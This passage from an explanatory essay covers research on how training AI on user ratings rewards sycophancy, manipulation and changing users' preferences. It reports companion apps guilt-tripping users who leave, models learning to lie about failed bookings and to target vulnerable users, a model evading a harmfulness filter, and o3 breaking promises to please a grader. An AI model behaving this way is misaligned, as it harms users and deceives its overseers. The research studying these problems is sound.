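| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The customers who gave the highest ratings got the worst outcomes. In one test, the model trained on immediate feedback told a buyer that two televisions had 8K when none did, while the model trained with hindsight correctly said none did. Training on immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course settings. In the shopping setting, it also harmed performance outside the training task, lowering Llama-3-8B's accuracy at recognising invented answers to general questions from 57% to 50%.

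Liang and colleagues compared two versions of Llama-3-8B in a study with 200 people across ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers learned whether the item met their requirement. Buyers could then return the item, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

| Measure | Immediate-feedback model | Hindsight model |
|---|---|---|
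| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At the point when a company would normally collect feedback, people could hardly tell the two models apart. Their initial ratings correlated with utility for the hindsight model, but not detectably for the other model. How informative a rating is therefore depends on the assistant being rated, and training an assistant to earn high ratings can make those ratings less informative.

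The study has clear limits. The researchers assigned the requirements, nobody spent their own money, and models that are weak by current standards wrote the chatbots' replies in advance. Partial hindsight also left room for the model to learn to mislead buyers. In one test, a buyer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the hindsight model presented a $950 machine as the only suitable one, omitting a suitable $770 machine. The buyer's hindsight covered only the item they chose, so the feedback did not penalise the omission. Another limit is that finding the right television is an operational goal, whose outcome a buyer learns within days. Mara would need months to find out whether an assistant had made her a better programmer, so her rating tonight would depend far more on prediction.

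### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

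The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the effect worse in some cases.

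Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the launch process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily in future. OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, to give more weight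 to hands-on testing, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model before release.

This is a company's early account of its own mistake. OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much that signal contributed. The episode is still good evidence that a change can do well in an A/B test even though its developer regards it as bad for users. It is also evidence that feedback can help correct such a change, since users' reactions were among the signals that alerted OpenAI within days. However, the flattery was easy to notice, and students would have much less to complain about if a tutor left them slightly less competent each month.

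### Companion apps and the moment of leaving

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. They earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so longer use tends to bring in more revenue. Users often say goodbye before they close the app. In the two-system model, a goodbye is a moment when system 2 has taken control, and the app can detect it.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye and recorded the reply, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers classified the replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the 1,000 replies used emotional manipulation, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was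 leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, or described it grabbing the user by the arm. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. The audit can't show whether designers wrote the tactics or the models learned them in training.

The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They recruited 1,161 adults to chat with a purpose-built AI companion for 15 minutes and send a farewell, after which participants could leave or carry on. On average, those who got a plain goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages, while those who got "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

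The "one more thing" hook kept people chatting by making them curious, while anger led people to send more messages, often to tell the chatbot off. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. In about 75% of 250 conversations where participants replied to a manipulative farewell, they said again that they wanted to leave. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged.

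These results fit the two-system model well, because engagement rose with no sign of a matching benefit. But the participants were paid, had used the chatbot only once, and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Losing a minute and a half also does not subvert anyone's long-term goals.

People who have decided what place an app should have in their lives provide a closer test. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, and collected chat excerpts from most of them. One woman had decided to delete her companion after an exam, but its farewell made her "second-guess everything". Another participant wanted to leave an app but found its animated characters so lifelike that he went back. When a third tried to end the relationship, the chatbot threatened to kill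 itself. Interviews with 16 volunteers can't show how common this is. Ten of them were still in a relationship with a companion, often because they valued its support.

Chat histories suggest what a system might learn if its developers rewarded it for longer conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after either the participant or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. It lasted over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations, and people who are already absorbed may both prompt the romantic messages and talk for longer. But if such messages even partly cause longer conversations, training for length would favour them.

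Knowing about the tactics gives people some protection. The HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a summary of Harvard Business School's farewell research, reports that people are less likely to stay out of curiosity when they perceive an intent to manipulate them. An interviewee in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of chatbots as emotional support, started avoiding companion apps after learning how they handle goodbyes. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people recognised a manipulative design but said it still influenced them.

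### Is alignment short-sighted?

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), by Denton, Davani and colleagues, most of them at Google, argues more generally that current training methods assume that what users prefer in the moment reliably indicates what will benefit them over time. The researchers call the resulting neglect of later consequences "alignment myopia". In the research they survey, the same use of AI often brings an immediate benefit and a delayed harm. Handing over a task saves effort now but may weaken the skill behind it. An AI companion relieves loneliness but may make friction with other people harder to bear, and flattery can comfort people while making them less willing to repair a quarrel. Ratings capture the immediate benefit but mostly miss the later harm. Denton and colleagues do not claim that training methods are the only cause of these harms.

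Immediate feedback is often informative. When Mara asks for a command to rename some files, she runs it and knows at once whether it worked. OpenAI still regards a thumbs-down as a usually reliable sign that something went wrong. Ratings are most likely to mislead when the benefit comes late or the user can't check it, as with the televisions. Sharma and colleagues found that users give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment, which suggests that misleading ratings matter outside the laboratory too.

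Training on checkable tasks and written principles should also reduce flattery and false claims. But Denton and colleagues point out that principles usually govern single replies, so they may not cover a pattern of replies over months.

Concern for reputation may restrain crude manipulation while leaving companies free to use the most effective kind. Defenders of the industry can argue that companies profit from long-term trust and will lose customers they exploit. De Freitas and colleagues tested something close to this by showing 1,137 people a farewell from a fictional companion app and asking whether they would stop using it. On a 100-point scale, the intention to quit averaged 46 after a neutral farewell, 74 when the chatbot grabbed the user's arm, and 70 when it said it existed only for them. After the "one more thing" hook it was 43, not significantly different from the neutral farewell,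 although this tactic had kept people longest in the earlier experiment.

Some developers have nevertheless improved quickly. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 26 models for behaviour such as flattering users, posing as human and prolonging conversations beyond what users asked for. The lowest violation rate fell from 27.2% of checks in April 2026 to 13.8% in September. xAI's models went from the highest rate to the lowest in 19 months, while the rate for three successive Claude Opus models hardly changed, from 30.8% to 28.6%. The study used messages selected as likely to provoke violations, so these rates overstate what happens in ordinary use. The results show that such behaviour is not an inevitable result of current training, but they don't establish whether commercial self-interest caused the improvement.

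A company that plans for the long term still has to measure something, and the obvious choice is retention, meaning whether people still use the product months later. Denton and colleagues point out that recommendation platforms have already tried this. After finding that clicks diverged from users' interests, the platforms turned to "long-term value", but they mostly measured it by continued use, which is compatible with addiction and weaker relationships.

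The two-system model helps to explain why. Mara returns whenever her expected benefit is above zero, so retention is the same whether that benefit is 3 or 0.1. Retention can even improve because the rest of her life has got worse. With p at 0.8 and the other numbers as before, a visit lasts nine clips and gives her 8 units of value, while the same time spent elsewhere would give her 9, so she stays away. But suppose the app has already taken up many evenings she would have spent with friends, those friendships have faded, and W has fallen from 1 to 0.8. The same time elsewhere is now worth only 7.2, so she comes back. Retention rises, although she gets 8 units from time that used to give her 9. Kleinberg and colleagues hold W fixed, so this example goes beyond their model, but the arithmetic is the same.

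## Incentives to change what people want

A system rewarded for satisfying people can serve the wants they already have or change those wants into ones that are easier to serve. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a social media algorithm that maximises clicks can get more of them by changing users' preferences to make the users more predictable. He also argued that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable than others.

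An AI tutor that ends every answer with a teaser wastes Mara's evenings, but she still wants to become competent and may eventually notice that she isn't. If a system makes her stop caring about competence, she no longer has a reason to complain.

Russell's argument is about which behaviour would earn the most reward. It does not show that any algorithm has found it. In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, gave the argument a precise form, but they still treated it as an open question whether recommendation systems had found that behaviour.

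### A decision process in which the person can change

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. It consists of states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function that scores each step. Having only one reward function amounts to assuming that the person's standards never change. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption and define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

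- S is the set of states of the world outside the person.
- Θ is the set of evaluative states the person could be in. An evaluative state θ covers everything that affects how they judge things, including preferences, beliefs and moods.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is a family of reward functions, one for each θ. Each gives the score that the person would assign to a step if they were in that evaluative state.

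A person in one state of mind can judge what happens in another. For example, someone sober can have a firm view on whether a friend should give him his car keys later, when he is drunk and demanding them. The same person can therefore rate the same action highly in one state and poorly in another.

In an ordinary decision process, the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. When a person's preferences can change, the best policy may depend on which version of the person scores it. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" when no single policy is best according to every version. Developers then have to choose a rule for combining the scores, which is partly an ethical choice.

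An objective creates an influence incentive, in the paper's sense, if every policy that maximises it makes the person develop differently from how they would have without the system. The definition also covers influence that is a side effect of pursuing something else, because it does not require the system to represent the person's preferences or aim to change them.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

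In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing him the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The two versions of Bob score these actions as follows:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

No policy is best for both Natural Bob and Influenced Bob. Natural Bob never wants to see the content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob always wants to see it, even if he were to stop being one.

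Suppose the developers maximise real-time reward, which means that whoever Bob is at each step scores that step:

U = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), for t from 0 to H − 1

H is the horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up reward. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning approximately optimize this objective, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

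Bob starts in his natural state, so he scores the first act of influence at −100. Once influenced, he scores every later one at +100. Over H steps, constant influence earns −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200, while doing nothing earns 10H.

| Horizon (H) | Always influence | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influence is optimal when the horizon H is greater than about 2.2, which means three or more steps. This holds even if the system has no preference for conspiracies, because it loses some reward once to make a change that raises its reward at every later step.

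The result depends partly on these values, which Carroll and colleagues made up. If natural Bob scored the first exposure at −1,000, influence would still become optimal, but only from a horizon of 13 steps. If influenced Bob scored the content at +10 or less, influence would never become optimal, because each later step would score no more than doing nothing and the system could never make up the initial loss. In the long run, the size of that loss matters less than whether the changed person gives higher scores.

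### The condition in Theorem 1

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result in their Theorem 1, which covers finite, deterministic settings where the person has two evaluative states, an old one and a new one. The person moves to the new state only if the system takes a particular influence action, and can never go back. Bob's case differs slightly, because he recovers when the system does nothing, but the sums above lead to the same conclusion.

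Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step in the long run. The theorem's condition is that, for some policy and some positive number ε:

r̄(after influence) − max r̄(without influence) > ε

The first term is the policy's average reward once the person has changed. The second is the highest average reward any policy can get without changing them. If the first is larger and the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward will influence the person. In Bob's case the averages are 100 and 10.

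The proof relies on the new state being reachable in a fixed number of steps, which limits the loss from getting there. The advantage of being in that state exceeds εh after h steps, so it eventually outweighs the loss. Because the setting is finite, one horizon is long enough for influence to beat all the alternatives.

The condition does not depend on whether the change is good. It can hold for a tutor that gets a pupil to enjoy algebra and for a feed that radicalises Bob. It can also fail, because some changes make people harder to please, and a system rewarded for satisfying people can have an incentive to prevent those changes. Suppose Mara, as a beginner, rates an assistant's code 9 out of 10, but would notice its flaws and rate it 6 once she was competent. A system that maximised her ratings would do better if she remained a beginner. If she would have become competent without the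 system, holding her back would count as influence under the paper's definition.

An AI system can change what people want by limiting their options, without persuading them of anything. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player who likes delivering plates of soup more than carrying onions. In their model, people come to enjoy whichever task they do. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes carrying onions can do more of what they enjoy. A robot that maximises the player's real-time reward therefore has an incentive to block the plates until the player gives up and starts carrying onions. The player's tastes adapt to the remaining options, much as the fox's do in Elster's *Sour Grapes*.

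### Holding on to the original preferences

Developers might try to remove the incentive by scoring every step with the person's initial preferences, so that a system gains nothing if the person changes and would now score it higher. This works if they record Bob's preferences while he is in his natural state, because the system then leaves him alone.

If the developers record Bob's preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to show him conspiracy content forever. Suppose Bob then returned to his natural state by chance and no longer wanted the content. The system would turn him back into a conspiracy theorist, because the recorded preferences still score the content at +100 and its absence at −100. Carroll and colleagues warn about this lock-in. Whether it protects or traps Bob depends on when the developers recorded his preferences.

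Maximising a person's initial preferences can also create an incentive to change the person. A system that maximises Derek's initial preferences will motivate him to become a poet. This changes his standards, and by his new standards he scores each step at −10. The system's total excludes these scores, so its best policy would be the same if they were −10,000. Maximising initial preferences can therefore leave a person arbitrarily badly off by their own later standards.

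Derek's case is less clear-cut than Bob's. He said he wanted to be a poet even if it didn't make him happy, and an assistant that gave up on that goal at his first complaint might fail him too. But people learn from trying things. A system that considers only Derek's initial view can't tell a bad week from a well-founded discovery that he chose the wrong life.

### Why changing the horizon is not enough

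Influencing Bob increases total reward only when the horizon is at least three steps, so developers might try to keep horizons short. This prevents some influence, because a system can't learn a ten-step strategy from five-step training episodes, and a short horizon leaves less time to make up for an initial loss of reward.

However, a short horizon also leaves out harm that comes later. Clickbait gets a click now but leaves readers disillusioned with later recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, but warn that doing so could enable slower strategies, such as getting users addicted.

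In one of their worked examples, the incentive to influence people appears and then disappears as the horizon grows. Doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence loses 10 on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one per step. Over five steps, influence earns a total of 4 and doing nothing earns 5. Influence is ahead at every horizon from six steps (10 to 6) to 15 steps (19 to 15), but at 16 steps it falls behind (15 to 16). Extending the horizon from 5 steps to 10 would therefore create the incentive, and extending it from 10 to 20 would remove it. A real system has many ways to influence people, each with its own thresholds, so a horizon that rules out one may allow another.

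It can also be hard to tell what horizon a system has. Suppose a video site always recommends whichever video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. The site looks short-sighted because it makes one choice at a time, but each prediction covers the rest of the session, and the company keeps retraining the predictor on sessions that its recommendations produced. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this procedure converges on the policy that a system planning over the whole session would choose.

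### Eight ways to combine the scores

If no horizon is safe, developers might look for a better rule for deciding whose scores count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules. The table shows the behaviour each rule favours when Bob and Derek start in their original states and the horizon is long enough for influence to be worthwhile.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
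| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Influence | Do nothing |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence | Influence |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Do nothing | Influence |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Do nothing | Influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, with influence forbidden | Do nothing | Do nothing |
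| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Do nothing | Influence |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each with a veto | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Final reward gives the strongest incentive for influence. Even with a horizon of one step, showing Bob conspiracies scores 100 by the preferences he ends up with, while doing nothing scores 10. Carroll and colleagues consider RLHF similar to this objective, because raters judge a reply after it has had a chance to affect them. Hindsight feedback on purchases corrects a buyer's false beliefs about the product, but it would not help here because, once influenced, Bob is content with what he got.

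Real-time reward can even favour influence that every version of a person opposes. In another example from the paper, a person in their first evaluative state scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and in their second scores them at 25 and 20. Both versions want the system to do nothing. But the person scores everything higher in the second state, so the system gets the most reward by moving them into it and keeping them there until the last step.

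Adding up scores from different versions of a person assumes that those versions use the same scale. A defender of real-time reward might say that if natural Bob dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, his −100 should be a larger penalty for longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues reply that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the two would keep making their scores more extreme. Clicks and ratings don't show how to convert one Bob's scores to the other's scale.

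The paper's last objective, ParetoUD, avoids these comparisons. "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability", which requires every version of the person to consider the system's policy at least as good as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every θ in Θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π when version θ of the person scores every step. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it cannot improve for one version without making it worse for another. For example, Taylor is stuck choosing between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would disagree about which career is better, but all versions of Taylor agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. It is not allowed to show Bob conspiracies, because natural Bob would veto that.

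However, giving everyone a veto often prevents the system from acting. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa while an AI personal trainer considers nudging her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want to be nudged, but energised Diana would be glad of it. Her scores are the same as Bob's, so under ParetoUD the trainer does nothing. Many people would think the system should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but no general formula can produce both answers from the scores alone. The cases differ in facts that the model omits, such as whether Diana asked for a trainer and whether the conspiracies are false.

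*Constructive Alignment* also argues that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. The paper accepts that AI systems will influence people and proposes constraints on how. One constraint is that people must not reject what happened when they judge it by their final preferences. On its own, this would permit what happened to Bob. Another limits how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences away from a baseline. For education, *Constructive Alignment* suggests that the baseline could be the effect of a human tutor. This limit would slow Bob's conversion, but one strict enough to protect him might also have kept Bill from coming to love classical music.

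The formal model has another gap that matters for higher-order goals, because its reward functions score actions and outcomes but not the change from one evaluative state to another. Natural Bob can say how much he dislikes conspiracy content, but he can't say that he would accept having his views changed by an honest argument and not by a feed built to keep him watching. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that letting people express such preferences would help capture which influence is legitimate.

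### Training on simulated users

An incentive to influence people doesn't guarantee that a system will learn to do so. Training reinforces only behaviour that the model tries, and the model may never try manipulation, especially if earlier safety training has made it rare.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would find such strategies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on this feedback, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process. They used four settings:

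- In therapy conversations, users described a strong desire to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the model tried to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of it.
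- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.
- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters produced similar results, which suggests that the behaviour wasn't limited to one small model.

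Most of this behaviour was flattery or lying, which didn't change what users wanted. The booking setting came closest to Russell's point. When the model couldn't get someone a ticket to New York, it could ask whether they really wanted to go in such weather, and a user who no longer wants the ticket has no reason to give a thumbs-down. The advice setting also resembled Bob's case, because the model gained from a choice that raised the user's later ratings.

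The simulated users were easy to exploit by design, and real people would often react badly to a therapist who recommended drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users had background descriptions that made them independent, and these users gave sensible feedback. A minority seemed gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving the others appropriate advice. The model still targeted these users when their descriptions left out that they were gullible.

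This result makes the experiment more relevant to real products, because its conclusion holds even if only a few users reward harmful advice, as long as the model can identify them. Paid raters offer some protection, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its reply. But a user's messages, or an assistant's memory of earlier conversations, can provide that information.

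The researchers then tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by adding standard safety examples to the training data, but this did little in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder for GPT-4o-mini to detect.

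Standard tests would have given developers little warning. Training on user feedback often left scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks unchanged, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored the same as before training. Adding safety examples improved the scores, so a developer relying on these benchmarks could have concluded that the safety training had worked, even though the model still gave harmful encouragement in the therapy setting.

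When the researchers let the model write out private reasoning before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. They interpret this cautiously, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces an answer. Still, the result suggests that a developer who looked only for hostile intentions in the reasoning could miss the problem.

The conversations in these experiments lasted one or two turns, but slowly changing someone's values would take far longer. Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and did not significantly increase harmful behaviour. They blame their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, which is reasonable but untested by their experiments. The users were also simulated, so the experiments can't show how far real people's views would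 change.

### Models that aim to please the grader

The models in those experiments may have learned separate tricks for separate situations. A more capable model could learn a more general strategy of working out what earns reward and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader (whatever process scores its outputs) and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

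Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model trained to be helpful and one that pursues a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. To distinguish them, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed models' beliefs about what graders and users prefer. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of a model on different versions. One version described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another, and the other version reversed these preferences. If both copies write in the style their grader supposedly prefers, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'.

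It was important that the documents described users' preference as conflicting with the grader's. If they had described only the grader's preference, a helpful model might have assumed that users wanted the same thing. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise that as a test.

They applied the method to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025. The run included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more strongly as training went on, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little over training. This counts against the explanation that later versions were simply better at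 absorbing the documents.

The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other set described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
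|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was either the least or the most honest, depending on what it believed about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

These experiments contain no user whose wants could change, so they are only indirect evidence about influence. They matter because they suggest that a model could act on an incentive without having been rewarded for each specific tactic. The model trained by Williams and colleagues had to stumble on each tactic and receive a thumbs-up for it. A reward-seeking model that believed its score depended on user satisfaction could try to raise that score in situations it had never met in training. Nobody has used this method to test whether such a model would choose to change what the user wants.

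The findings on honesty also suggest that good grading could help, since the late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader valued honesty. But this only works for behaviour that graders can see. A grader can check whether a model kept a promise within one task, but will rarely see whether Mara cares less about competence after a year of using an assistant.

Højmark and colleagues point out that their evidence for growth during training comes from one run of one model family, and that most of their tests were short programming tasks. The versions they tested had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They also cite signs of related behaviour in newer models. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even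 though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. This doesn't show that the model was trying to please a grader, although it would have to be aware of one to do so.

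## How far conversations with AI move people's views and motives

In 2026, five teams published randomised experiments that tested how far an AI system could change real people, which studies with simulated users can't show. Their results range from almost no effect after eight weeks to a large effect after a single conversation.

### Four things a conversation can change

It is easy to read too much into these results, because a conversation can change at least four things. In Mara's case they would be:

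- **An opinion.** She comes to think that companies will soon stop hiring junior programmers.
- **A motive.** She feels less like working on tonight's exercise.
- **A long-term aim.** She gives up on becoming a competent programmer.
- **Her view of which wants to act on.** She no longer minds that her desire for a ready answer usually wins.

Any of these can change without the others. Mara could become pessimistic about jobs and keep studying because she enjoys it, or lose interest for a week without dropping her aim. One change can also lead to another, since someone who expects no jobs has a reason to choose another career. But an experiment that measures only Mara's opinion can't show whether this happened.

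### Persuasion in a single conversation

AI systems have large effects on opinion when they argue a case and the other person stays to discuss it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. Most of the human persuaders could prepare in advance and compete for prizes of up to £1,000.

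| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems seem to have persuaded people more than the debaters did by saying more. Debaters who practised against the AI did not close the gap, but limiting the AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length did. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to 12. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and participants were poor at telling when their partner had made things up.

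In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, while those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more.

Most of the effect wore off. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When the researchers offered the donors a new bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

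### Persuasion that people don't notice

An AI system can also shift opinions without seeming to argue. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some were given a writing assistant that favoured one side, and the assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards.

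Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, followed this up with two experiments published in *Science Advances* (described in Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in schools. Some wrote unaided, some saw suggested phrases that favoured the tests and could accept them by pressing a key, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing unaided. Those who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those who saw neither the suggestions nor the list. The list had a smaller effect. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions.

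The other experiment had 1,097 participants and covered four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks beforehand, and found that people with the biased assistant moved from their original views while the control group did not. Warning people about the bias before they wrote, or telling them immediately afterwards, did not reduce the shift. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Neither experiment tested whether the shift lasted.

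In all these studies, the researchers chose the topic and participants had to engage with it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of the voters into three groups.

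For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. It was told to do so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction. At the end of the eight weeks, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

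| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, so it allows comparisons between different scales. The one-point change in support is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

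The hidden arguments were rare. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings. For people who received at least one argument because of the instruction, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

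Hidden persuasion can still work. In an earlier test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. Some got a version secretly instructed to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the others got a balanced version. The secret instruction shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the eight-week campaign. Like the writing assistants, it worked on people who were already paying attention to the topic.

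### Do small influences add up?

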